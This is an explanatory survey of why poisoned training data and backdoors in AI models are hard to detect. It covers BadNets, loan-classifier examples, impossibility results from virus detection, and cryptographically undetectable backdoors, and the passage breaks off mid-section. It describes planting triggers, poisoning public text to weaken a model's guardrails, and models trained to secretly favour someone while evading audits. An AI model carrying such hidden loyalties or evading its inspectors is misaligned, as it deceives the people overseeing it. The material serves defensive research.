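# Limits on detecting poisoned training data and backdoors in AI models

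## Poisoned data, backdoors and what a detector is asked to do

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A trigger can be a word, a small patch of pixels, a topic or a date. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by tampering with the model directly. Many researchers call backdoors "trojans".

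The first known poisoning attack dates to 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). Backdoors in neural networks followed with an experiment in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), and researchers have been building detectors ever since. The best a detector can do depends on who did the tampering, what the detector can examine, and what it has to return.

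### How a few examples become a backdoor

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bank that wants software to decide on loan applications. The software, a classifier, takes an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested sum, and outputs "approve" or "deny". It is a fixed formula containing a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights from past applications whose right answers the bank already knows, so nobody writes the decision rules. The training program runs an old application through the formula, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this many times.

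In symbols, training looks for weights Θ that make this sum small:

L(F_Θ(x₁), z₁) + L(F_Θ(x₂), z₂) + … + L(F_Θ(x_S), z_S)

Here x₁ is the first application, z₁ is its right answer, F_Θ is the formula with weights Θ, and S is the number of applications. The loss, L, measures the gap between the formula's output and the right answer. Every example adds a term to the sum, regardless of who supplied it or why.

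Suppose someone adds training records in which the requested sum ends in 7413 ($27,413, for example) and the label is "approve", however poor the applicant's finances. The loss on these records falls only if the model learns to approve sums with that ending. Real applicants mostly ask for round sums, so almost no honest record contradicts this pattern. Training can therefore reduce the total loss by treating ordinary applications as before and adding a response to the ending. The resulting classifier works normally except when the requested sum ends in 7413, in which case it approves the application.

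Gu and colleagues produced this effect in a network that reads handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, added a few bright pixels to one corner of each copy, and labelled it as the next digit up. They then retrained the network with these copies added to the training data. The retrained network mislabelled more than 99% of images with the trigger, while its average error on ordinary images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the untampered network. Some filters in its first layer seemed to respond only to the trigger.

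Loan data are no safer from backdoors than images. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in models trained on several datasets, including one of about 589,000 loan records. Changing a single field was enough to trigger a backdoor. With 3% of the training records poisoned, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer almost every time in all but one of the combinations of model and dataset, and accuracy on ordinary records barely changed. Some triggers used values outside a field's normal range, which a careful inspector might notice. Others combined three common values that rarely occur together.

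### Who tampers, and what they control

A contributor controls some of the training data and nothing else. At the bank, this could be one branch that sends in its loan histories. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), a case study from the insurance business, concludes that altered data from one branch could be enough. But contributors can't see everything that happens to their data afterwards. If the bank rounds every sum to the nearest hundred before training, the 7413 pattern disappears. Head office may also attach the labels itself, which leaves the branch in control of only the applications. NIST calls poisoning without control of the labels clean-label poisoning and notes that it typically takes more poisoned examples.

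Anyone who publishes text may contribute to the training data of a language model trained on public text. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that was later used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Users could afterwards get around the model's safety guardrails. In a more controlled test, researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic poisoned 0.1% of the text in a model's first stage of training, and the backdoor survived later training on clean data (reported in 凤凰网科技, *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？*, 2026).

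A supplier who trains or fine-tunes the whole model for a customer can implant a backdoor without poisoning the data. *CatBack* (2025), a study of backdoors in tabular data, lists two other routes, tampering with the training code and altering the weights after training. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the researchers have shown that small changes to a model can implant a backdoor without retraining. Gu and colleagues require only that the supplier's model reach the accuracy the customer demands on test data the supplier has never seen. Pleiter and colleagues point out that if the supplier withholds the training data, the customer has no records to screen. Someone who downloads a ready-made model from a public repository is often in the same position.

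An insider is an employee or contractor of the developer with privileged access, which may include the data, the code, the weights and even the logs that would show who changed what. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. A developer's investigators have more to work with than a customer does, since they may hold the original data and earlier versions of the model, but they lose this advantage if the insider has tampered with those too.

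### Four tasks that share a name

People use "detection" for four different jobs.

| Task | What it takes in | What it returns | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging poisoned examples | The training set, often with a model trained on it | A list of suspect examples | Passing a poisoned example; flagging a clean one |
| Judging a finished model | The model, sometimes with clean models for comparison | A verdict or a score for the whole model | Passing a backdoored model; condemning a clean one |
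| Trigger recovery | The model, usually with an idea of the behaviour to look for | One or more candidate triggers | Missing the planted trigger; returning a pattern nobody planted |
| Runtime detection | One incoming input, with the model | "Triggered" or "ordinary" | Letting a triggered input through; stopping an ordinary one |

Success at one of these jobs is weak evidence of success at the others. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained models to secretly favour a particular person or group. Auditors who could only question the finished models seldom caught them, and did only somewhat better once they knew whom the models favoured. Monitoring the training data reliably identified the poisoned samples. On that evidence, a bank that holds the loan histories is much better placed to detect poisoning than one that holds only the classifier.

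Yet often only the classifier is available to examine. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that many organisations get their models from outside vendors or public repositories and see little or none of the training data. For this reason TrojAI, a research programme started in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, concentrated on finished models.

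Trigger recovery can find what looks like a backdoor in a clean model. Suppose an inspector searches the loan classifier for any small change that turns denials into approvals. Setting the income field to ten million dollars will probably do it, even if the classifier has no backdoor. Pleiter and colleagues ran into this problem with data on forest types, where high elevation values pushed even a clean model towards a single answer. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojans" for shortcuts that a model learns from clean data, such as a link between cows and grassy backgrounds. An attacker can sometimes exploit these shortcuts just like a planted trigger.

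Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored language models for testing detectors in *ToxScreen*. In an extreme case, 97% of randomly chosen words flipped the label of a model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe. The planted trigger came top of the list, but that ranking is not informative when almost any word flips the label. An inspector could still sensibly reject the model, because changing the label in response to almost any word is abnormal in itself. An inspector can therefore judge a model correctly without recovering its trigger.

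Runtime detection is a less demanding task, because the bank can hold back an application that looks wrong even if it never finds out whether its classifier has a backdoor. Mitigation is the separate task of making a backdoor harmless, whether or not anyone has found it.

### Error rates and access

The detection rate is the share of poisoned or backdoored items that a detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean items that it flags. Judging a detector requires both rates, since one that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

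When poisoned records are rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most flagged records are clean. Suppose the bank has 500,000 records, of which 500 are poisoned, and a screening tool with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The tool flags 475 poisoned records and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than one in eleven flagged records is poisoned. The other 25 poisoned records go into training unnoticed. Whether 25 are enough to create a backdoor has to be tested, but for large models the number needed can be surprisingly small. The harm a false alarm does also depends on the task. Throwing out 5,000 clean records from half a million does the bank little harm, but stopping 1% of live applications means holding up thousands of honest customers.

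A detector with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, while one with white-box access can also read the model's architecture and all its weights. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* illustrates black-box access with a company that has no experts and simply tries the finished model on new data, and white-box access with a company that knows exactly what model it ordered and examines the insides. NIST uses the two terms for what an attacker knows, but here they describe what the detector can see, as they do in the work of Goldwasser and colleagues.

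Hughes and colleagues consider an inspector with white-box access, who can read every weight and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no clean version of the model to compare with, and no assurance that there is anything to find. They argue that earlier work often gave the detector more help than a real auditor would get. It is hard to interpret a published detection rate without knowing what help the detector had.

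### Why good test results show little

The bank's obvious check is to test the classifier on past applications that it kept out of training. This works against cruder poisoning that makes a model worse across the board, which NIST says ordinary performance figures will usually reveal. It works badly against a backdoor because, as Goldwasser and colleagues explain, random spot-checks miss wrong behaviour on rare inputs.

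If a fraction p of ordinary applications carries the trigger, a test on n applications includes at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is roughly np when np is small. If one application in a million ends in 7413, a test set of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. The bank would need about three million test cases to raise that chance to 95%.

Hitting the trigger once would not help the bank much, because it would see one wrong approval and have no reason to single it out. The models that Pleiter and colleagues trained on loan records were right only 66% or 67% of the time without any poisoning, so one more mistake among thousands would not stand out. The approval may not even count as a mistake if the applicant happened to deserve the loan.

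Backdoors sometimes have side effects. Hughes and colleagues found that backdoored models' average accuracy on four general tests stayed within about 2.5% of clean models', but on the test that measures truthfulness, some backdoored models' scores shifted by as much as 10%. A tester could notice a shift that large, but the researchers measured it against a matching model trained without the poison, which the bank doesn't have.

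### Five meanings of "undetectable"

Goldwasser and colleagues complain that earlier work on backdoors used "undetectable" informally, so rival groups kept announcing better attacks and better detectors with no way to settle the dispute. Researchers use the word for at least five different claims.

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, however long it runs. It may still be possible to answer the question for a particular case, such as one loan classifier. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows at most as a polynomial in the size of the input, so someone with unlimited computing power might still be able to tell the models apart. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if no test does much better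 than guessing, even with unlimited computing power.

It is sometimes impossible to tell from the data alone whether a pattern is a backdoor. If a dealer in a farming town sells a popular tractor for $27,413, and the farmers who borrow that sum nearly always repay it, the bank's records would link the digits 7413 with "approve" for an honest reason. Those records could look just like the records of an attack. NIST cites research showing that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features without some assumption about the attack.

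The weakest claim is that today's tools miss a backdoor, and it may no longer hold once someone tries another tool. Hughes and colleagues ran three sophisticated search methods on their models, and none recovered a planted trigger. They then tried a list of about 24,000 words and word fragments one by one, and the planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test settings. However, they had added the trigger to the list themselves.

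## Why no program can recognise every virus

The claim that detection is undecidable goes back to research on computer viruses in the 1980s. In *Computer Viruses* (1987), Fred Cohen defined a virus as a program that can change other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly a modified one. He also argued that no program can correctly sort all programs into viruses and harmless ones. Cohen had built a virus as an experiment in November 1983, and in each of five trials on a Unix system it gave him full control in under an hour.

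### Cohen's argument

Suppose someone has written a perfect detector, D. It reads the text of any program, always finishes, and returns "virus" if the program would infect other programs and "harmless" if it wouldn't. Now consider a program P that runs D on P's own text and infects another program only if D returns "harmless". (A program can get hold of its own text, for instance by reading its own file.)

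If D returns "virus", P stops without infecting anything, so it is harmless. If D returns "harmless", P infects another program, so it is a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so it can't be perfect.

The argument does not depend on how D works, so it applies to every possible detector. A programmer could add a rule to D for handling P, but the result would be a new detector, and a new version of P would defeat it in the same way.

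Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, credit Franz Steinparz with noticing a small gap in the argument. Running P also runs D, so if D is itself a virus, P causes an infection whatever D returns, and "virus" is the right answer. Cohen had therefore ruled out only detectors that are not viruses themselves. He gave a more formal proof in 1989, based on the halting problem.

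### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. His proof also uses a program that does the opposite of whatever the supposed algorithm predicts.

Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, shows how a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem. Evans takes any program Q and alters it so that everything it writes goes to a temporary copy of the file system, which the computer then throws away. The altered Q can't infect anything, but it stops if and only if the original does. A second program runs the altered Q to the end and then infects a file. This second program is a virus if Q stops and harmless if Q runs forever, so a perfect virus detector would reveal whether Q stops. No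 algorithm can do that for every Q, so a perfect virus detector can't exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result far beyond viruses. As *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) states it, the theorem is that any nontrivial extensional property of Turing machines is undecidable. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. A property is extensional if it depends only on the program's output for each input, not on how the program is written, and nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't.

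"Approves every application for a sum ending in 7413" is a property of this kind. Suppose the bank's loan classifier could be any program. An inspector could write a program that runs an arbitrary program Q and, once Q stops, runs a classifier known to have the property. The combined program has the property if Q stops, but never approves anyone if Q runs forever. Deciding whether it has the property would therefore reveal whether Q stops, which would again solve the halting problem.

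### A virus that defeats every detector

By Cohen's theorem, every detector gets some program wrong. The theorem leaves open whether a detector could be made specially for each virus, and Cohen believed that one could. Chess and White (2000) disproved this in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* by describing a single virus that no algorithm can detect without error, even if the algorithm's designer has fully analysed a sample.

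Their virus, W, is a family of programs that produce one another. Each program runs a subroutine on itself and stops if the subroutine returns "true". Otherwise it replaces the subroutine with a random program and spreads. The replacement can be any program, including any detector. Suppose C is a detector for W, and one version of the program has C as its subroutine. If C flags this version, the program stops without spreading, so C has flagged a program that isn't a virus. If C passes it, the program spreads and belongs to W, so C has missed a virus.

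Chess and White then relaxed the requirements. The detector must still flag every program infected with W and must not flag any program free of viruses, but it may give any answer about programs infected with other viruses. This doesn't help, because the version containing C is always either infected with W or free of viruses.

They thought this had little practical effect. No user would complain if a scanner flagged a program that was closely related to a live virus but did not spread. Scanners already gave false alarms on an enormous number of programs that nobody would ever have on a computer. In everyday work, researchers mainly used Cohen's theorem to dismiss any claim to detect "all possible viruses known and unknown".

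### Viruses of limited length

Antivirus software usually looks for known viruses of limited length. The length limit makes the problem decidable, but *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete* (Spinellis, 2003) proves that it can still be very hard if the virus changes as it spreads.

A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is easy to check and an efficient algorithm for the problem would give efficient algorithms for all other problems whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists. The classic example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula made of true-or-false variables is true for any combination of their values. The formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀" is true when x₀ is false and x₁ is true. With N variables, there are 2ᴺ combinations.

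Spinellis showed that a perfect, efficient detector could solve satisfiability. He designed a virus that contains a formula, a counter set to zero and a flag set to "false". Each generation uses the counter's binary digits as values for the formula's variables and switches the flag to "true" if they satisfy the formula. It then adds one to the counter. By the time the counter reaches 2ᴺ, where N is the number of variables, the virus has tried every combination.

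The detector must now decide whether a program whose flag is "true" and whose counter is at 2ᴺ descends from the original virus. The program does if and only if some combination satisfies the formula. In the example above, the flag switches to "true" when the counter is 2, which is 10 in binary and so makes x₁ true and x₀ false.

This difficulty goes away if a few false positives are acceptable. Spinellis points out that a scanner could flag every program containing this virus's copying code, whatever the values of its flag and counter. This would take time proportional to the program's length. The scanner would sometimes flag a program that could not have descended from the virus, but users would probably accept that.

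### What antivirus tools give up

The impossibility proofs rest on four premises, and working tools get by without at least one of them.

| Premise of the proofs | What antivirus tools do instead |
|---|---|
| The input can be any program | Look for known viruses, or limit the time and memory a program may use |
| The detector makes no errors | Accept some false alarms and some missed viruses |
| The detector gives an answer in every case | Allow "don't know" |
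| A program can contain the detector and do the opposite of what it predicts | Update the detector after the virus's author has finished writing, or watch the program from outside and stop it |

Cohen's example of a working detector looked for one particular virus, which put the line "1234567" at the start of every file it infected. The detector checked the first line of each file. An attacker who knew about the check could change the line to "123456", and the defender would then need a new check. Another approach compares each program with a known clean copy, but a clean copy can be hard to get, as Ken Thompson's compiler attack illustrates.

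Selçuk and colleagues describe a tool that compares programs with templates of malicious behaviour, such as sending mass email, and returns either "yes" or "don't know". It caught all 14 variants of two families of email worm. It missed a third family because the prototype couldn't follow calls to a particular software library. It raised no false alarms on harmless programs, although it failed to analyse about 2% of them.

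MineSweeper is a tool for finding malicious behaviour that starts only on a certain date or command. This problem is much closer to detecting backdoors than recognising viruses is. Finding all such behaviour in arbitrary programs is undecidable. MineSweeper follows the branches in a program's code, records the condition for taking each one, and uses a solver to look for an input that meets the condition. It found the trigger in every piece of real malware its developers tested, in 2 to 28 minutes. That is a good record, but it doesn't guarantee that MineSweeper will find the trigger in other programs.

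### A neural network is a finite function

Most neural networks are more limited than arbitrary programs. A feed-forward network, such as the loan classifier, performs a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed size and then stops. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide, for every AI model, whether its outputs always meet a given standard. But they explain that the question is decidable, "though untractable", for a feed-forward network. If the input is L bits long, an inspector can run the network on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and check each output.

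Cohen's trick doesn't work against this exhaustive check. A network can't contain the checker, because the checker runs the network 2ᴸ times. If it did, a single run of the network would take more work than 2ᴸ runs.

The inspector still has to specify what to look for. At the bank, the inspector might ask whether some four-digit ending always leads the classifier to approve an application. The inspector could answer that from a complete table of inputs and outputs, but a "yes" wouldn't prove that anyone had tampered with the classifier.

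For a very small model, making such a table is realistic. Suppose the classifier uses only the requested sum (100,000 possible values), the applicant's income (a million values) and age (100 values), which makes 10¹³ possible applications. A computer that processes a million a second would need about four months, and a hundred such computers would need little more than a day. Adding a name and address with 50 characters in total, each a letter or a space, multiplies the number of applications by more than 10⁷¹.

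The handwritten digits that Gu and colleagues used are images of 28 × 28 pixels, each with 256 possible levels of grey. The number of possible images is

256⁷⁸⁴ = 2⁶²⁷² ≈ 10¹⁸⁸⁸.

A computer that had checked a billion billion images every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶ of them. Possible text inputs are also too numerous to check. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows (10⁵)¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ strings of just ten tokens. Checking them all at the same speed would take about 200 trillion times the age of the universe, and real prompts are often far longer.

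An inspector who guesses what the trigger looks like has far fewer possibilities to test. If the trigger consists of four known pixels in one corner of the image, there are about 4.3 billion possible patterns. If each of those pixels must be either black or white, there are only 16, and the inspector could try each one on a hundred images to see whether the answers change. Hughes and colleagues took this kind of shortcut when they tried some 24,000 words and word fragments one at a time. Trying every ordered pair from their list would have meant about 576 million tests. These searches are practical because they don't cover every case, so they can miss any trigger that doesn't fit the guess.

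### Checking a network without trying every input

An inspector with white-box access has an alternative to brute force. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so each ReLU is either on or off. Once the inspector fixes the state of every ReLU, the network reduces to linear arithmetic. Linear programming, a standard method, can then efficiently determine whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states to check.

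Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that this kind of checking is NP-complete. Like Spinellis, they started from satisfiability. Suppose a formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or c", and 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For each clause, a small piece of network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network then adds up the results for all the clauses. Its output can equal the number of clauses only if some combination of inputs satisfies the whole formula. Extra units rule out inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. Anyone who could efficiently find out whether a network can reach a given output could therefore solve satisfiability efficiently.

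*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) repaired flaws in the original proof, so the result stands. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), checking remains hard even for networks with a single output and only one layer of units between input and output.

These results describe the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. Each network was tiny by today's standards, but its 300 ReLUs still allowed about 10⁹⁰ combinations of states. The researchers were able to prove several safety properties because many of the ReLUs did not matter to the properties being checked.

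Looking for a backdoor is even harder, at least in the worst case. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) analyses a question much like the bank's, which is whether any trigger forces a chosen output whatever the rest of the input contains. Someone who guessed the right trigger would still have to confirm that it works on every possible input, and doing so is already as hard as the checks described above.

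Wurm proved that the question is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ when each part of the trigger comes from a finite list of values. Σ₂ᴾ is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems. Even an inspector with a perfect tool for checking what a network does over a range of inputs could not always find the answer with a polynomial number of uses, unless the higher levels of the hierarchy turn out to be no harder than the lower ones. Most theorists doubt that they will.

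Wurm's definition is too strict for real backdoors. Gu and colleagues' trigger worked on almost every image, but a single exception makes the answer to Wurm's question "no".

The work also suggests why some tools report triggers that nobody planted. To make the search easier, these tools let each part of the trigger take any value in a continuous range. Wurm constructs a tiny clean network in which a trigger value of ½ forces the chosen output, but the only permitted values, 0 and 1, do not. At ½, the network treats a statement and its opposite as both false, which no permitted input can cause. A tool that searched the continuous range would report a backdoor in this network.

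### Models that run code or keep a memory

The finite-function argument depends on a limit on how much a model can read, store and do. Melo and colleagues point out that putting a model in a loop can remove that limit. An AI agent, for example, may call a language model repeatedly until the model signals that the job is done. If nothing guarantees that the agent will ever stop, the halting problem applies again. A fixed limit on the number of steps makes the question decidable.

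*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that even a ReLU network with no more than four units in any layer can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, if its four outputs are repeatedly fed back as its next four inputs. If there is no limit on the number of rounds, it is undecidable whether any starting point in a given region ever leads to a forbidden result. Limiting the number of rounds makes the question decidable. It is then NP-complete when the difficulty is measured against the limit itself, and complete for NEXP, a far harder class, when measured against the number of digits needed to write the limit down.

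This construction stores the machine's entire memory in the digits of exact numbers. Those digits may go on forever, but real hardware rounds them. Four 32-bit numbers have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations of values, so on a real chip the network must eventually stop changing or start repeating itself, which makes the question decidable.

Filtering the programs a model writes is a different problem. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a model that can produce any finite text and a filter that inspects the text before anyone uses it. They prove that a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If the rule forbids programs that do something harmful when they run, no such algorithm exists, and every filter is wrong about infinitely many outputs. They make clear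 that this result doesn't show how often a filter would be wrong in ordinary use.

A coding assistant may have a backdoor that changes the code it writes when a prompt contains a trigger. If its prompts and answers are limited in length, the assistant computes a finite function, so whether a trigger changes its code is decidable in principle. No program can decide in general whether the resulting code would ever do harm, but the user may not need to predict that. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified list of actions if it sees every action before it happens and can stop it. The monitor only has to recognise the next action.

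Any system that runs code does so on a computer with finite memory. Evans notes that such a computer has a finite number of possible states, so a program that runs for more steps than there are states must have repeated a state and will never stop. In principle, this makes the halting problem solvable for any real computer. But even 16 kilobytes of memory allow 2¹³¹⁰⁷² states, a number with 39,457 digits (Evans's essay mistakenly says 81).

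Most model backdoors are therefore better explained as hard to find because of the time needed to check a model, rather than because of undecidability. With unlimited time, an inspector could find out everything that a loan classifier, an image classifier or a language model with a length limit will ever do. In practice time is limited, so the inspector has to rely on knowing something about the trigger, or on the network being easier to check than the worst case. The hardness results in this section don't rule out either of these, because they don't show that an attacker can deliberately make a backdoor hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can do this if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

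## Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In the proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker is an outside supplier who trains a bank's loan classifier. The bank knows exactly which training procedure it ordered and can run any efficient test. The question is whether the supplier can still hide a backdoor in the classifier.

### Telling two training procedures apart

Call the agreed procedure Train. It takes labelled examples, draws some random numbers, and returns a classifier h that outputs +1 for "approve" or −1 for "deny". A backdoor consists of two more procedures. Backdoor is the dishonest supplier's version of training, and it returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret, the backdoor key. Activate takes any application x and the key, and returns an application x′ that differs only slightly from x but gets the opposite decision:

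h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a supplier who uses Activate to run an illicit "profile-cleaning" service. Customers would pay to learn which small details of their application to change.

Train uses random numbers and could return any of an enormous number of classifiers, so the definition of undetectability compares the two training procedures. A guessing game makes the comparison precise. A referee tosses a coin, runs Train if it lands heads and Backdoor if it lands tails, and gives the classifier to an inspector. The inspector knows how both procedures work but hasn't seen the coin or the key, and must guess which one produced the classifier.

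Someone who guesses blindly is right half the time. An inspector who relies on a detector is right with probability

½ + ½ × (detection rate − false alarm rate).

A backdoor is computationally undetectable if, for every efficient detector, the difference between the rates at which it flags backdoored and clean models is negligible. A detector may still flag 95% of backdoored models, but then it also flags almost exactly 95% of clean ones. "Negligible" means that as n, the size of the models and keys, grows, the difference eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fraction of this form. An inspector can't make use of such a small difference even by combining results from many models, each made with a new key.

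An inspector with unlimited computing power might still detect a backdoor that no efficient test can find. Suppose a program stretches a random 128-bit key into a million random-looking bits. It can produce at most 2¹²⁸ different strings, a tiny fraction of all strings of that length. Someone with unlimited time could run the program on every key and check whether a given string is among the results. At a billion billion keys a second, this would take about ten trillion years. Cryptographers consider such a program secure as long as nobody finds a much faster method, and computationally undetectable backdoors have the same kind of protection.

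Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so if Train produces accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too. For the same reason, triggered inputs must be vanishingly rare among ordinary applications. Goldwasser and colleagues prove one theorem about inspectors with black-box access and two about those with white-box access.

### A trigger that only the supplier can make

The black-box theorem relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update comes from them. The signer uses a secret signing key to compute a valid signature for any message, and publishes a matching verification key that anyone can use to check signatures. Without the signing key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a new message in a reasonable time, even after seeing signatures on many other messages.

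The proof uses a classifier with a signature check running beside it. The check treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as the least significant digits, as a possible signature. It overrides the classifier's decision if the signature is valid and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

Suppose an inspector finds an application on which this model and the original disagree. The application must contain a valid signature, since the models are otherwise identical. The inspector doesn't have the signing key, so they must have forged the signature, which should be infeasible. Apart from a negligible chance of a lucky forgery, an efficient inspector will therefore get the same decisions from both models on every application they test, and can't use those decisions to tell the models apart.

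The theorem covers every training procedure and requires only that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The classic candidate is multiplying two large prime numbers, because recovering the primes from their product seems very hard. Cryptographers can build a signature scheme from any one-way function.

An inspector can find a backdoor that approves every sum ending in 7413 by trying all 10,000 four-digit endings. Trying every possible signature is infeasible, because common schemes use signatures of several hundred bits or more. That length also limits where a supplier can use them. A requested sum with 100,000 possible values carries fewer than 17 bits, too few to hold a signature, but a photograph or a long document has plenty of room.

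The signature also makes the backdoor hard to copy. Anyone who learns a fixed trigger, such as the ending 7413, can use it and pass it on. A signature is valid only for its own message, so each application needs a different one, and seeing any number of triggered applications doesn't help anyone make another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. Many clean classifiers already have adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that produce a wrong output, so the definition requires only that seeing triggered inputs doesn't make new adversarial examples easier to find.

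An inspector with white-box access may well notice the signature check. The proof doesn't show that the check is hidden, and the network contains a group of units that verify signatures and have no obvious role in judging loans. But some signature schemes need only four layers for verification, so adding the check doesn't deepen a network that already has four or more. Goldwasser and colleagues think a supplier could sometimes hide the check better, but they don't prove it.

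An inspector who recognises the check still cannot activate it, because the verification key does not help produce signatures. The inspector has good reason to reject the model but cannot recover a trigger or show the bank a single wrong decision.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

To defeat white-box inspection, a backdoor must leave no suspicious part in the network. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is possible for random Fourier features, a training method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The method produces a network with one hidden layer. It fills this layer with random numbers drawn from a bell curve and never adjusts them. Training sets only the output weights, which determine how much each hidden unit counts. If an application x is a list of d numbers, the decision is the sign of

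w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m)).

Here m is the number of hidden units, g₁ is the first unit's list of d random weights, b₁ is a random shift, and w₁ is the unit's output weight. To calculate g₁·x, the network multiplies each number in g₁ by the matching number in x and adds up the results.

The dishonest supplier follows this procedure on the bank's own data, except that it draws the random weights from a source with a hidden pattern. The backdoor key matches the pattern, so adding the key to any application shifts every cosine by about half a turn. This turns each cosine into roughly its negative, so the sum changes sign and the decision flips.

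An inspector who could detect the pattern could also solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang presented in 2021. The problem supplies many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of d bell-curve numbers and z is a number between 0 and 1. Either every z is purely random, or it follows the rule

z = γ(y·s) + e, keeping only the part after the decimal point.

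In this formula s is a secret direction, γ is a large fixed number, and e is a little random noise. Someone who knows s can calculate γ(y·s) for each pair and see that it nearly matches z. A slightly wrong s gives no match, because multiplying by γ magnifies the error until the digits after the decimal point are meaningless. The task is to tell, without knowing s, whether the pairs follow the rule.

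Anyone with an efficient detector for the backdoor could use it to solve CLWE. They could convert the pairs into first-layer weights, finish the training honestly, and run the detector on the resulting network. The network would be one that Train produces if the pairs were random, and one that Backdoor produces if they followed the rule, so the detector's result would show which kind of pairs they were.

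Bruna and colleagues had proved that CLWE is at least as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the task is to find a point that is nearly the closest to the origin, not counting the origin itself. This is easy in two dimensions, even if the grid is skewed, but in hundreds of dimensions nobody knows an efficient method that works for every lattice.

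The proof therefore shows that a detector that did noticeably better than guessing on typical backdoored networks could be used to solve the underlying problem for every lattice, including the hardest. NP-completeness does not give an attacker this assurance, because it concerns only the worst case.

The backdoor stays hidden even if the supplier hands over the training data and the random numbers used in training. A bank might demand a mathematical proof that the supplier ran exactly the agreed program on exactly the agreed data. The supplier could truthfully provide that proof for a classifier with a backdoor, unless the proof also had to cover how the random numbers were generated.

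### The version for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar theorem for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs. In this case the supplier's random weights vary slightly more than they should along one direction, which involves only a few of the input's numbers. Detecting such a direction is the sparse PCA problem. (PCA, or principal component analysis, is a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most.)

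Researchers believe sparse PCA is hard because of a graph problem called planted clique. Imagine a million people, any two of whom know each other with probability one half. By chance, in some groups everyone will know everyone else. According to *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model* (2026), the largest such group in a crowd of n people has about 2 log₂ n members, which is at most about 40 here. Now suppose someone secretly picks 100 people and introduces them all to one another. An inspector with unlimited time could find the planted group by checking every possible group of 100.

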